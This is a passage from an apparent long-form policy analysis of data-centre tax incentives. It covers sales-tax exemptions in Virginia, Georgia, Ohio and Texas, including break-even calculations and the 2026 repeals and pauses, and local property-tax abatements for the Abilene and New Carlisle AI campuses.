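| 30% (Georgia's estimate) | −$1.13bn | +$0.47bn | −$0.66bn |
| 38% (break-even) | −$0.82bn | +$0.82bn | $0 |
| 90% (Virginia's estimate) | +$1.31bn | +$3.18bn | +$4.49bn |

At 90 per cent, Virginia's state and local governments all gain, and the exemption would be hard to call wasteful from the state's point of view. But much of the gain would come at the expense of other states, which would otherwise have taxed the same buildings. At 30 per cent, local governments still gain, but by less than the state loses. They could not compensate the state and still come out ahead, so the exemption would fail the fourth test of pork, whether the beneficiaries would be willing to cover the cost.

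VEDP's table shows a gain of only $1.25 billion at a but-for share of 90 per cent. It estimates that governments would have $0.86 billion without the exemption and $2.11 billion with it. But VEDP gets the $2.11 billion by subtracting the forgone sales tax from the revenue governments actually collect, even though they don't have to pay the forgone tax out of that revenue. VEDP acknowledges part of the problem in its list of limitations, which says the effective cost should exclude tax on data centres that would not have come. By its method, the exemption would need a but-for share of 75 per cent to break even. If the 90 per cent is right, the table understates the gain from the exemption.

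In other ways its figures are probably generous. VEDP treats existing jobs as "saved", on the theory that a data centre might close if it couldn't replace its equipment tax-free. It also ran the model separately for fiscal 2024 and 2025 and added the results, so it seems to double-count the taxes of anyone who worked in both years. This has a limited effect because most of the revenue comes from local taxes. Halving the state revenue estimate would raise the break-even point only from 38 to 42 per cent.

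The calculation leaves out the cost of public services for data centres and their workers, and any local incentives, which VEDP had no data on. It also excludes revenue after the fifth year, when the building will usually still be there. And it compares tax forgone at the start with revenue that arrives over several years, without discounting the later revenue.

Electricity is probably a more important omission. JLARC's 2024 study found that data centres were paying their full cost of service under existing rates, but it also estimated that growing demand could add $14 to $37 a month, after inflation, to a typical Dominion Energy household's power costs by 2040. How much of that increase is due to the exemption again depends on the but-for share, and a data centre that moved to a neighbouring state on the same regional grid might still push up Virginia's power prices.

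In November 2026 the auditors published new figures for the state treasury alone. According to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026), companies saved an average of $811.5 million a year between fiscal 2021 and 2025, and the activity that the exemption attracted produced $179.4 million a year in state tax. The state would have lost the other 78 cents of each dollar only if it could have collected all the forgone tax. If 90 per cent of the investment would not have come without the exemption, the state gave up about $81 million a year, less than it gained.

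The new figures still make the exemption look worse for the state than VEDP's do. They imply that the treasury breaks even only if the exemption attracted roughly 80 per cent of the investment, compared with 58 per cent on VEDP's figures. The 80 per cent result is about the same whether it is calculated from the auditors' 90 per cent assumption or their 100 per cent one. The auditors left out local taxes, so their result doesn't show that Virginia as a whole lost money, but it does suggest that something close to the state's own optimistic assumption must hold for the state to get its money back.

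### Georgia's cost and a sample local tax bill

Georgia exempts data centres from state and local sales tax until 2033. In counties with more than 50,000 people, a project has to invest $250 million and create 25 jobs. In the smallest counties, the minimum is $25 million and five jobs. The state gave up $474 million in fiscal 2025, and Justice and Shepherd expect the annual cost to reach $867 million by 2030.

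They estimated that the 30 per cent of activity caused by the exemption brought the state $41.5 million in fiscal 2025, or about 9 cents for each dollar forgone. As in Virginia, this ratio overstates the loss, because the state could not have taxed data centres that never came. Applying the break-even formula to their figures gives a loss of about $290 million for the year. The state treasury would need a but-for share of about 77 per cent to break even, close to the figure for Virginia's treasury. At the 90 per cent the researchers assumed in 2022, the treasury would have gained about $77 million.

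The study also reports a much higher return of $2.86 in value added for every dollar of forgone revenue. Value added is roughly the extra income of businesses and households, not money that comes back to the treasury. The researchers compared this return with the $1.32 that would have resulted if the state had collected the tax and spent it on public services.

The advantage disappears if the aim is jobs. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025) credits the exemption with about 10,100 jobs in fiscal 2025, most of them in construction. Spending all $474 million on public services would have supported about 10,400. But Georgia could have collected only about 70 per cent of that money if 30 per cent of the data centres had gone elsewhere.

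Justice and Shepherd also asked whether counties give away the property tax that the state's exemption helps them gain. They combined four large projects around Atlanta, with nine buildings and $6.5 billion of investment, into a typical three-building complex worth $2.28 billion, including $1.81 billion of equipment. Its full local tax bill would be $33.6 million a year, of which counties and cities would cancel $5.9 million and collect $27.8 million.

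So in this small sample, local governments kept most of the money. They may not have needed to give up even the $5.9 million, but the researchers did not have enough data to estimate a but-for share for individual counties. As in Virginia, the state gives up most of the sales tax and the host community collects most of the new revenue.

### The 2026 budget dispute

In 2026 Virginia's exemption became the main obstacle to a state budget. The Senate wanted to end the exemption early, while the House wanted to keep it. The chief negotiators were both Democrats, L. Louise Lucas for the Senate and Luke Torian for the House. Lucas represents Portsmouth, on the coast, far from the main data-centre market. Torian represents part of Prince William County, which borders Loudoun and has a large data-centre industry. This split fits the theory of pork, though the positions of two legislators prove little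 about the rest.

The Commonwealth Institute argued that the state could spend the forgone sales tax on its communities instead, and opponents told Sowers that the exemption was costing much more than data centres paid in property tax. On VEDP's figures, whether the opponents' claim is right depends on how many of the data centres are credited to the exemption. If all of them are, local revenue alone would exceed the forgone sales tax. At Georgia's figure of 30 per cent, the claim is right, because the exemption would produce $1.09 billion in local revenue and lose $2.26 billion in sales tax.

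Defenders of the exemption worried about whether companies could rely on the state. Jason El Koubi, VEDP's president, had told legislators in December 2025 that companies needed predictable policies to forecast their long-term costs. *Virginia's business reputation at the center of state budget impasse* (Khalil, 2026) reported that by June the state's reputation with business was central to the dispute. This argument has some force even if only a small share of new projects depend on the exemption. Companies had already bought land and put up buildings expecting the exemption to last until at least 2035, and ending it early would make the state's other promises less believable.

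Supporters could also point to how the exemption compares with other incentives. Cardinal News (2026) reported that JLARC compared five categories of incentive and found that the data-centre exemption produced the most jobs, output and income. As by far the largest incentive, it would be expected to lead on totals, but it also ranked second in labour income per dollar. These results also depend on the but-for share.

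The two sides settled in late June, about a week before the new fiscal year. They kept the exemption and added a capped tax on data centres' electricity use (Aton, 2026, *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*). It was the country's first statewide tax of its kind, according to *Virginia Approves First Data Center Power Tax but Keeps Billion-Dollar Incentive* (Taylor, 2026). One reaction quoted in *Legislators, advocates on Virginia’s new data center tax and regulation scheme* (Kutner, 2026) called the deal "a good first step".

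The settlement was milder than the action in Ohio, where the governor paused the subsidy itself. Virginia's companies keep their full exemption and return some of the money through a new tax collected in their power bills. That tax is capped, while the tax they save on equipment has no limit and rose by half between fiscal 2024 and 2025. If the cap stays and the savings keep growing, the new tax will recover a shrinking share of what the state gives up.

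## Ohio and Texas: exemptions that cost far more than forecast

The tax that Virginia's companies save has no limit because a sales-tax exemption, unlike an earmark, is not for a stated sum. When the Gravina bridge became more expensive, Alaska had to find the difference. An exemption applies to a type of purchase, however much of it companies buy, so its cost each year is

forgone revenue = tax rate × exempt purchases

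Legislators set the tax rate, but companies decide how much to buy, so the cost of an exemption can rise without a vote. At Ohio's state rate of 5.75 per cent, exempting $1 billion of servers costs the treasury $57.5 million, and exempting $10 billion costs it $575 million.

Ohio expected its exemption to cost $136 million in 2025 but gave up nearly $1.6 billion. In Texas the cost rose from no more than $30 million a year before 2023 to at least $1.3 billion in 2026.

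### How Ohio's forecast missed by $1.4 billion

The Ohio Department of Taxation estimates the cost of each state tax break every two years, and legislators use the estimates to write the budget. The department's *Tax Expenditure Report* of November 2024 put the cost of the data-centre exemption at $130.4 million in fiscal 2024 and assumed it would grow about 4 per cent a year, to $148.0 million in fiscal 2027. In May 2026 the department released the actual cost, which CBS News reported in *Ohio data center tax break cost $1.4 billion more than expected*. Signal Akron also reported the local sales tax forgone in 2025.

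| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| State tax forgone, forecast | $130m | $136m |
| State tax forgone, actual | $555m | $1,569m |
| Actual cost as a multiple of forecast | 4.3 | 11.6 |
| Local sales tax forgone, actual | $167m | $446m |

The forecast covers fiscal years and the actual figures may cover calendar years, but a six-month difference could not explain errors this large.

The department attributed the miss to the industry's rapid growth since November 2024 and to confidentiality rules, which prevented it from publishing what companies saved because fewer than ten had claimed the exemption before 2024. *Ohio calls time on data-center tax break after cost balloons* (Levy, 2026) reported that the state had based its projection on past use. That method works for a mature industry but was bound to fail for one about to start buying AI servers.

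Growth can't be the whole explanation, though. The report came out four months after fiscal 2024 ended, yet its estimate for that year was less than a quarter of the actual cost. Confidentiality explains why the public didn't see the real numbers, but not why the department's own estimate was so low. The department may not have known the real numbers either, since exempt purchases produce no tax payments to count.

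The new figures may be somewhat too high. Companies with exemptions reported investing $27.2 billion in 2025, and about $37 billion in 2024 and 2025 together. Multiplying each year's investment by the full tax rate of 5.75 per cent gives almost exactly the official cost for that year. The department therefore seems to have counted the full tax on all investment, although wages and land carry no sales tax and some agreements exempt only half the tax. Even if the true cost in 2025 was half the official figure, it was still almost six times the forecast.

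The low estimate shaped the debate for more than a year. When legislators voted in 2025 to end new exemptions, they thought the cost was about $136 million. In March 2026, *Another chance to stop data center sales tax exemption* (2026), an appeal by the progressive research group Policy Matters Ohio to end the exemption, still put the cost at "more than $140 million a year". Zach Schiller, the group's economist, had long suspected that the official estimates were too low, but the true figure surprised even him.

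Ohio could correct its mistake. Utah has repealed its reporting requirement for data-centre tax breaks and cannot say what its exemption costs, so an error as large as Ohio's could go unnoticed there indefinitely.

### Contracts that last until 2058

Ohio's exemption dates from the early 2010s, when a Republican legislature wanted to attract technology companies. Companies apply to the state's development department, and a board called the Tax Credit Authority decides whether to approve each award. Mihalik (2026), the department's director, told legislators that 18 companies have agreements. Early agreements often exempted 100 per cent of the tax for up to 40 years, while recent ones have generally exempted 50 per cent for 10 to 15 years.

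Amazon, Meta and Google signed the largest agreements between 2014 and 2018, under Governor John Kasich. *Ohio's biggest data centers secured decades of tax breaks* (2026) describes the terms. Each company received a full exemption for 15 years on any data centre it built in the state, rising to 40 years once the company has invested $8 billion. The minimum annual payroll was $4 million for Meta, $2.5 million for Google and $1.5 million for Amazon, enough to pay about 20 people $75,000 each.

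These three companies each had to invest $8 billion to earn a 40-year term, a target that must have looked demanding in 2014. They account for roughly three-quarters of Ohio's data-centre development. If they made the same share of the investment in 2024 and 2025, they spent about $28 billion in those two years, more than the $24 billion they needed in total.

The state's own record of the agreements also understated what they could cost. A development department spreadsheet, which Signal Ohio obtained from Democratic legislators, listed commitments of $2.3 billion to the 18 companies, including $600 million each for the big three. The $600 million is almost certainly the total tax on the minimum investment of $8 billion, though some press accounts treated it as an annual sum. It is 7.5 per cent of that investment, close to the combined state and local tax rate. The spreadsheet included a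 warning that the exemption was "uncapped" and the final cost could be much higher. State and local governments gave up more than $2.7 billion in 2024 and 2025 alone, which already exceeds the listed total.

These contracts limit how much any reform can save. Brian Chavez, a Republican senator who helped to negotiate the 2026 bill, said of them, "that cake is baked and half eaten", according to WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026). Mihalik suggested that the state could try to renegotiate, but the companies have little reason to agree. Congress could take back the Gravina earmark within months of passing it, whereas Ohio's legislature can close the exemption to new applicants but Amazon's lasts until at least 2055, Meta's until 2056 and Google's until 2058.

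### The repeal Ohio's governor vetoed and the freeze he ordered

Ohio's legislature tried to close the programme before anyone knew its real cost. The 2025 budget bill would have barred the Tax Credit Authority from making new data-centre agreements after 1 October 2025, according to the Ohio Legislative Service Commission, the legislature's research staff. Legislators wanted the money to help pay for an income-tax cut. Matt Huffman, the Republican speaker of the House, complained to WVXU (2025) that someone building a restaurant, a house or a warehouse got no such exemption on materials.

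Governor Mike DeWine, also a Republican, vetoed the provision. He argued that data centres attract other businesses and can greatly increase the tax base of local schools, WLIO reported. The tax benefit depends on how much the host community charges. In New Albany, the centre of Ohio's industry, all 17 data centres have property-tax abatements of 65 to 100 per cent for 15 years. Loudoun County in Virginia collects far more from its data centres than a city that waives most of their property tax, so Ohio's exemption may help the companies more than the communities that host them.

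Overriding the veto would have taken 60 votes in the House. When Huffman began counting them in March 2026, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Meta signed a letter urging him to stop. They wrote that ending the exemption would have created "tremendous uncertainty" for projects across the state, according to WYSU (2026). By June he had conceded that he didn't have the votes.

DeWine changed his position because of the cost figures. On 27 May 2026 he told the chair of the Tax Credit Authority to pause new requests while a legislative committee studied the industry. The authority could still consider one existing request at its meeting on 1 June, but would accept no more after that (Office of Ohio Governor Mike DeWine, 2026). That request was probably the $423 million exemption that a state representative criticised in a statement published by the Ohio House of Representatives. The pause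 doesn't affect agreements already in force, and companies can still build in Ohio if they pay the tax.

On 10 June the legislature came close to a permanent change with House Bill 646, which would have roughly halved future sales-tax exemptions, limited local property-tax abatements to 50 per cent, and created a separate electricity rate for data centres. Senate leaders withdrew the bill late that night because House Republicans wanted to abolish the exemption rather than reduce it. The law stayed the same, so the freeze depended entirely on the governor.

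DeWine said in August that it would last until he left office, according to WYSU's *DeWine* (2026). His successor, the Democrat Amy Acton, takes over in January 2027. She wants a moratorium on new data centres unless they cover their own costs, use union labour and build on former industrial land. Much of that needs the legislature's agreement. Donaldson's *Data center action is one question facing Ohio lawmakers* (2026) reports that a bill to end new awards from 1 October 2027 had its first hearing in mid-November. Kent Smith, one of the bill's two sponsors, also wants to recover money from companies that already have exemptions.

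The politics resemble Olson's account of small groups more than the logrolling that protected the bridge. Majorities in both chambers of Ohio's legislature voted to end new awards, and legislators didn't trade support for data centres in one district for support in another. A few companies defended the exemption, with help from the state Chamber of Commerce and construction unions whose members build data centres. Bill Blessing, the bill's Republican sponsor, called this coalition of labour and business "very formidable".

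The chamber also argued that scrapping the exemption would reduce total tax collections by $500 million over five years because companies would build elsewhere, Signal Ohio reported. As in Virginia, this depends on what share of data centres come only because of the exemption. If Georgia's estimate of 30 per cent applied to Ohio, the data centres that would have come anyway would owe about $1.4 billion a year in state and local sales tax at 2025 levels. For Ohio to end up worse off, it would have to lose an implausible amount of other revenue. At 90 per cent, the remaining data centres would owe only about $200 million a year, and the chamber could be right. In either case, existing contracts would prevent the collection of much of this tax.

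### Texas: a small forecast that was right at first

Texas passed its exemption in 2013 as House Bill 1223. Officials estimated at the time that it would cost the state nearly $15 million for 2014 and 2015, according to ABC13 Houston's *Texas Senate Committee members review law on tax breaks for data centers* (2026). Gainey (2026), in *Texas lawmakers question whether multibillion-dollar data center tax break still benefits the state*, put the expected loss at $14 million at most.

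That forecast was reasonable for the years it covered. Cobler and Mahajan (2026), in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*, found that the exemption cost between $5 million and $30 million a year from 2014 to 2022. It then cost more than $150 million in 2023 and at least $1.3 billion in 2026. Legislators could learn almost nothing from a two-year estimate about the cost of a tax break that would still be in force when the industry changed.

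The later forecast was more clearly wrong. In 2023 the Texas comptroller, who collects the state's taxes, projected that the exemption would cost about $180 million in the two-year 2027–28 budget. The office now expects a two-year cost of $3.2 billion, about 18 times as much. As in Ohio, the forecasters missed what was already happening. The exemption cost nearly as much in 2023 alone as they expected it to cost over the two later years. Cobler and Mahajan think even $3.2 billion is probably too low, because so many data centres are under construction.

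The exemption costs about $40 per Texan in 2026, compared with roughly $130 per Ohioan in 2025. Few residents would notice either amount, but the total in Texas would pay for the state's entire school-voucher programme.

Texas has also done little to check that companies meet the conditions of the tax break. By July 2026, 138 data centres had qualified, and the state had audited 20 of them and found six out of compliance, according to *Audits lag for Texas data centers getting sales tax break* (Cobler, 2026). At the same rate, about 35 of the other 118 would also be out of compliance, though auditors may have started with the cases that looked most doubtful.

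The reaction in Texas is striking because Republicans control the state and have long presented it as a good place for business. Martinez (2026), in *Greg Abbott recommends data center industry crack down*, reported that in June 2026 Governor Greg Abbott recommended legislation to regulate the data-centre industry. The Senate Finance Committee held a hearing on the exemption on 27 July. Within days, Republican senators were backing away from their earlier support for data-centre tax breaks, according to Blankley (2026), in *Texas Senators backtrack on voting for bill enabling rapid data center expansion*.

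The committee's chair, Joan Huffman, has the most influence over what happens next. In April she called the new figures "unsustainable" and said she would consider repealing the exemption or reviewing it closely. *Senator Joan Huffman files legislation that would repeal tax exemptions* (KRIS 6 News, 2026) reports that she announced a repeal bill on 10 November. The legislature will take up the question when it meets in January 2027. The savings from a repeal would depend largely on whether data centres that have already qualified keep their exemption. Texas has ended an incentive this large before, a cut in manufacturers' school property taxes that it closed after the annual cost passed $1 billion.

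### Repeals and pauses in other states

By March 2026 more than a dozen states were curtailing or rewriting their exemptions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Center Backlash Forces States to Rethink Generous Tax Break* (2026). Few have ended the tax break outright. Maine repealed its subsidies, while Ohio, Illinois and Massachusetts paused theirs. A governor who orders a pause can usually lift it without the new law needed to reverse a repeal. Venable's *Data Center Tax Incentives Under Pressure as States Reassess Costs*, a law firm's guide for companies, gives the terms in Washington and Illinois.

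| State | Change | Takes effect | Existing projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Law taxes replacement servers and ends the exemption for refurbished data centres | 1 July 2026 | Pay tax on replacement servers; refurbished centres lose the exemption |
| Illinois | Governor pauses new incentive agreements | 1 July 2026 | Not covered by the pause |
| Ohio | Governor pauses new applications | After 1 June 2026 | Keep their agreements |

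Washington made the smallest change on paper, but it may matter more than the pauses. A company can still equip a new data centre tax-free, and pays tax only when it replaces the servers, after the building is already up. On the figures in Walczak's comparison, replacements account for about 70 per cent of the tax on a $1 billion data centre over 15 years. Washington has therefore removed much of the open-ended cost while keeping the part of the exemption most likely to attract investment. Companies that plan ahead will still count the later tax when they compare states.

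Illinois Governor JB Pritzker announced his pause on 5 June, nine days after DeWine's, to put pressure on legislators, who had not raised data centres' electricity rates as he had asked in February. He planned to press them again in November, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Illinois Joins Ohio in Ordering Pause on Data Center Tax Credits* (2026). Arizona's budget negotiators were reportedly discussing a three-year halt to new exemption certificates. Each pause makes the next one less risky, because a company that leaves one state over tax has fewer states with exemptions to move to.

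Other states have kept their exemptions so far. Virginia kept its exemption in return for its capped tax on power. Michigan created an exemption in 2024 and was considering a bipartisan repeal less than two years later. Georgia's governor, Brian Kemp, vetoed a repeal in 2024. The state Senate passed another in March 2026, which would apply only to future projects.

Matt Brass, the sponsor of the Georgia bill, is hard to fit into the theory of pork, which predicts that a legislator will defend a subsidy when his district gains and the whole state pays. Brass voted for the exemption in 2018. He now lives down the road from the site of Project Sail, a proposed $17 billion data-centre campus whose developer promises his county $100 million a year in tax. But he said local opposition to the project "probably flipped me 100%". He would still allow data centres to come, as long as they paid sales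 tax like everyone else. The theory assumes that residents of the host district want the project, but people in a growning number of places don't want data centres nearby.

Georgia's exemption began in a more typical way, with one data-centre company, Switch, lobbying for it so hard that people called it the "Switch bill". Switch built a large campus west of Atlanta soon after the bill passed, though any company that met the conditions could use the exemption.

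### Whether an exemption is a subsidy at all

The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, object to calling these exemptions subsidies. They argue that a well-designed sales tax doesn't apply to business equipment, which is why states exempt factory machinery. On this view, a state that exempts servers is correcting a flaw in its tax.

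Taxing what businesses buy is a real flaw in a sales tax, which is meant to fall on what households buy. Companies pass the cost on, so customers pay tax on top of tax, which economists call pyramiding. Suppose a company buys a $100 server in Ohio, pays $5.75 in tax, and charges its customers $105.75 to cover the cost. If the service is also taxable, the customers pay another $6.08. The state then collects $11.83 in total, about twice what its tax rate implies. The Buckeye Institute (2026), a free-market research group in Ohio, made this argument to legislators and compared the data centre exemption to the state's "long-standing exemption for manufacturers".

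The argument is weaker where nobody taxes the final service. Ohio's sales tax doesn't apply to services unless the law lists them, and many users of an Ohio data centre live in other states. If the service is untaxed, exempting the server removes the only sales tax. Supporters can still reply that taxing equipment is a poor substitute for taxing consumption, and the tax does add roughly 7 per cent to the price of equipment.

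Official accounts can't settle the matter. Ohio's tax department lists the data-centre exemption as a "tax expenditure", meaning a departure from the normal tax, but it also lists the manufacturers' exemption, at $2.4 billion in fiscal 2025. According to News 5 Cleveland, the data-centre exemption is now the state's second-largest sales-tax break, after the manufacturers' exemption. The department says there is no accepted definition of a tax expenditure and takes no position on whether any is justified.

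A better test is whether everyone who buys the same equipment is taxed the same way. Ohio exempts machinery used in manufacturing, but a data centre qualifies for its exemption only if it costs at least $100 million and its owner applies to the state, which negotiates the size and length of the award. Three organisations that each buy $10 million of identical servers can therefore owe very different amounts of state tax.

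| Buyer in Ohio | State tax on $10m of servers |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Meta or Google, under an early agreement | $0 |
| A data-centre company with a recent 50 per cent award | $287,500 |
| A business with no exemption | $575,000 |

The principle of not taxing business equipment can't justify these differences or explain why states ask for jobs in return. Illinois requires $250 million of investment over five years and at least 20 jobs, and in poorer areas it adds a credit worth 20 per cent of construction workers' wages. Such requirements make sense if a state is paying companies to build there, but it would have no reason to impose them if it were only correcting its sales tax.

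Thresholds can be defended on practical grounds, because a state that can't afford to exempt every business may reasonably start with the companies most likely to leave. But that is an argument for a well-targeted subsidy, and its strength depends on the but-for share, meaning the share of investment that wouldn't have come without the exemption. The objection works against the view that servers should be subject to sales tax on principle, but it doesn't show that a negotiated exemption isn't a siting subsidy.

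It does affect how to count the cost. If the proper tax on servers is zero, Ohio has not lost $1.57 billion it should have collected. But the state still has to fund its budget, and businesses that don't qualify still pay tax on their computers. In 2025 Ohio moved further from equal treatment. The budget that would have closed the data-centre exemption also repealed a 25 per cent refund of the sales tax that electronic information companies paid on their computers. DeWine saved the exemption, which cost nearly $1.6 billion that year, but the refund, which cost about $1.1 million, ended.

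## Abilene, Texas and New Carlisle, Indiana: local abatements for OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing

A county that abates property tax mostly gives up its own revenue, unlike a state that exempts servers from sales tax. Two of the largest AI data centres in operation have such abatements. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, uses the one in Abilene, a city of about 126,000 people in west Texas. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the other, outside New Carlisle, a town of fewer than 2,000 people in St. Joseph County, Indiana.

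St. Joseph County excused Amazon, which owns the New Carlisle campus, from an estimated $1.9 billion in tax and expected to collect $722 million. Amazon was already constructing buildings when the county council voted on the abatement. Abilene granted its first abatement early enough that it could have helped attract the campus there, but the abatement was for a much smaller project, a planned bitcoin mine.

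### Size, owners and jobs

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts New Carlisle first and Abilene third. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits. The power and cost estimates below come from its profiles of the two sites, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* and *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*.

| | Abilene | New Carlisle |
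|---|---|---|
| Power available to the computers | 824 MW | 1,037 MW |
| Estimated cost so far | $31.2bn | $39.3bn |
| Investment announced | $47bn (2025) | $11bn (2024) |
| Owner of the chips | Oracle | Amazon |
| AI user | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Permanent jobs promised locally | 400 | 400 |
| Permanent jobs recorded | Forecast only | 935 (December 2025) |

Lancium, an energy technology company, owns the land at the Abilene campus and leases part of it to the developer Crusoe, which constructs the buildings for the cloud company Oracle. The campus uses less power than New Carlisle but has more computing capacity, equal to about 1.02 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle. Epoch AI expects New Carlisle to reach 1,925 MW in early 2028, which should give it more computing capacity than Abilene.

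### What St. Joseph County gave Amazon

In August 2024 the St. Joseph County Council approved two tax breaks for Amazon by seven votes to two, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Incentives approved for $11 billion Amazon data center project*. One halves the property tax on the buildings for ten years. The other cancels 85 per cent of the tax on computers and other equipment for 35 years. Bill Schalliol, the county's director of economic development, estimated that Amazon would save about $1.9 billion and still pay more than $722 million over the 35 years.

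Most of Amazon's tax savings come from the equipment. Each of the 16 planned buildings would owe $2.3 million a year, so halving that for ten years saves Amazon at most $184 million, about a tenth of the total. The tax break on the buildings looked modest beside another request before the council. When the council first discussed it, a components company was asking for a full abatement on a $40 million warehouse, falling to 55 per cent by the tenth year, according to Mazurek (2024), in *St. Joseph County officials eye tax breaks for massive Amazon data center*. NetChoice, a technology industry group, cites the 50 per cent abatement on the buildings as evidence that the county's incentives were only partial, although it is by far the smaller of the two tax breaks.

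Together they cancel about 72 per cent of Amazon's local property tax. Counties and cities cancelled about 18 per cent in the sample of Atlanta-area projects that Georgia's researchers studied.

Amazon also signed a "community enhancement agreement" to pay about $143 million for parks, schools, fire departments, roads and utilities. That is less than 8 cents for each dollar of tax Amazon saves. Carl Baxmeyer, a county commissioner, expected Amazon's tax payments to exceed $20 million a year, a little under a quarter of the county's annual budget, Data Center Dynamics reported.

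Amazon has created more than the 400 direct jobs it promised the county. By December 2025 the campus had 935 full-time employees, about 80 per cent of whom already lived in Indiana, according to figures that Schalliol gave to Hunt (2026). The state had announced at least 1,000 jobs but did not specify how many were in construction. On the county's estimate of the tax abated, the abatement costs $4.8 million per job promised and $2.0 million per job recorded. Over 35 years, the lower figure is $58,000 a year per job, while the average employee earns about $77,000.

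The true cost is probably higher, because the county made its estimate for an $11 billion campus and Amazon has already built one worth more than three times that. Like an uncapped sales-tax exemption, a percentage abatement grows with the value of what the company installs. Gerber (2026), in *Several Indiana cities sour on local tax breaks for data centers*, reported that the abatements cost the county $38 million in the first half of 2026. A full year at that rate would cost $76 million, compared with an average of $54 million in the county's estimate, or about $81,000 for each of the 935 jobs, slightly more than each job pays.

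None of this makes the deal a bad one if Amazon would otherwise have gone elsewhere. The break-even formula from Virginia works here too, except that with a single project the but-for share becomes the probability that the abatement decided the matter:

tax abated ÷ (tax abated + tax paid) = 1.9 ÷ (1.9 + 0.722) ≈ 72 per cent

If the chance of losing Amazon was below 72 per cent, the county could have expected more revenue by refusing. Counting the $143 million as if it were tax lowers the threshold to 69 per cent. Both figures leave out what the county spends on services for the campus.

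### Amazon started building before the vote

The order of events suggests that the chance was lower than that, at least by the time the council voted.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | Amazon, using the name Razor5, agrees to pay $1 million to survey land near New Carlisle |
| February 2024 | Contractors start clearing land on the northern site |
| Early April 2024 | The council receives the abatement papers; Amazon has not yet bought the land |
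| 25 April 2024 | The state announces the $11 billion project |
| June 2024 | Clearing starts on the southern site |
| August 2024 | The council grants the abatements; six of the first seven northern buildings are going up |

The clearing in February may have been for an electrical substation, which Hometown News Now reported was being prepared nearby. The work in August was clearly for the project, since Schalliol himself described the six buildings. Amy Drake, one of the two council members who voted no, pointed out that Amazon had already taken out eight building permits and won a large package from the state. She thought the project would probably happen anyway and said it was already happening.

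A company's expectation of an abatement can influence its choice of site, even if the abatement is approved after the choice is made. Amazon had good reason to expect this one. According to WVPE (2024), the council received the papers while the company was still free to walk away from the land. Indiana Public Media (2024) reported that when the state announced the project, Schalliol said local tax breaks would follow. If Amazon chose the site on that understanding, the abatement influenced its choice, and the August vote only confirmed the terms.

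The vote could also have affected how much Amazon built. The company expected to add buildings over another 10 to 15 years, and most of the computers had yet to arrive. If the council had refused the abatement, Amazon might have put some of them in another state. But the first buildings, the substation and the cleared land were in St. Joseph County, so leaving had become expensive. The council could have offered a smaller abatement for the later buildings and seen whether Amazon accepted it.

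Randy Figg, a council member who voted yes, told Gerber that economic development officials had indicated Amazon would leave without the tax breaks. Figg now thinks that was probably untrue and calls his vote a major regret.

Secrecy made it harder for residents to object early. The contract with Razor5 required confidentiality, so county officials would not name the company. Mazurek (2023) reported in *St. Joseph County officials eye another big development deal near New Carlisle* that the county was also enlarging an economic development area around the site and held a public meeting on the plan one day before a commission was due to approve it.

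### How a bitcoin campus became OpenAI's

Abilene's first abatement is more likely to have influenced a company's decision to build there. In December 2021 Lancium announced a campus in the city for bitcoin mining and other uses that need a lot of electricity. Lancium's chief executive, Michael McNamara, told CoinDesk (2021) that the company chose Abilene for its location, nearby wind and solar power, workforce and room to grow. He didn't mention tax, but the city and county approved the abatement that same month, while the final terms were still under negotiation. Lancium agreed to pay the city $486,000 a year for 20 years in lieu of taxes, according to Data Center Dynamics.

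The project then grew far beyond what the city had first approved. The figures for 2021 come from Area Development's *Lancium Plans Abilene, Texas, Data Center-Bitcoin Campus* (2021), and the others come from *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), an award application by the Development Corporation of Abilene, the city's economic development agency.

| Plan | Investment | Permanent jobs | Investment per job |
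|---|---|---|---|
| Lancium's campus, 2021 | $2.4bn | 57 | $42m |
| Crusoe's first two buildings | $3.4bn | 100 | $34m |
| All eight buildings, 2025 | $47bn | 400 | $118m |

The city and county amended the abatements as the plans grew. By the end of May 2024 contractors were clearing land for the first two buildings, and in June the Development Corporation of Abilene (2024) announced an amendment. The city and county amended the abatements again in 2025 to cover larger investments and let other developers, such as Crusoe, share the tax break.

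These later amendments probably had less influence on where the campus went. Lancium had owned the site for years and had built a 200-megawatt substation there in 2022. A gigawatt substation was under construction by March 2025. A company in a hurry would have had difficulty finding that power supply elsewhere, whatever the tax bill. The 2021 abatement may therefore have helped bring OpenAI to Abilene indirectly, by helping to attract Lancium, though nobody could have known in 2021 that this would be its main effect.

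### Abilene's tax bill

The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025) estimates that the eight buildings will bring in property tax of $22.6 million a year for the city and $18.0 million a year for Taylor County for 20 years. These annual sums equal 32 per cent of the city's property-tax budget for fiscal 2025 and 25 per cent of the county's. Over the 20 years, the two governments would together collect $812 million.

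The amount they gave up is harder to establish, because the agency published the tax that companies would pay but not the percentage abated. Save Abilene, an anonymous website by local opponents, puts the abatement at 85 per cent. Texas law limits such agreements to ten years, so if the opponents' figure is right, the amount given up depends on what the yearly $40.6 million represents.

If that figure is the 15 per cent left after the abatement, the full bill would be $271 million a year, and the companies would save $230 million a year, or $2.3 billion over ten years. If it is an average of ten abated years and ten years at full tax, the full bill would be $71 million a year and the total saving $600 million. The higher estimate seems closer, because $71 million is 0.2 per cent of what the campus has cost, which is low even for property that loses value as fast as computers do.

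| | Abilene | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|
| Tax abated | $0.6bn to $2.3bn | $1.9bn |
| Tax still paid | $812m over 20 years | $722m over 35 years |
| Tax still paid each year | $40.6m | $20.6m |
| Tax abated per job promised | $1.5m to $5.8m | $4.8m |
| Tax abated per job recorded | No count | $2.0m |
| Break-even probability | 42% to 74% | 72% |

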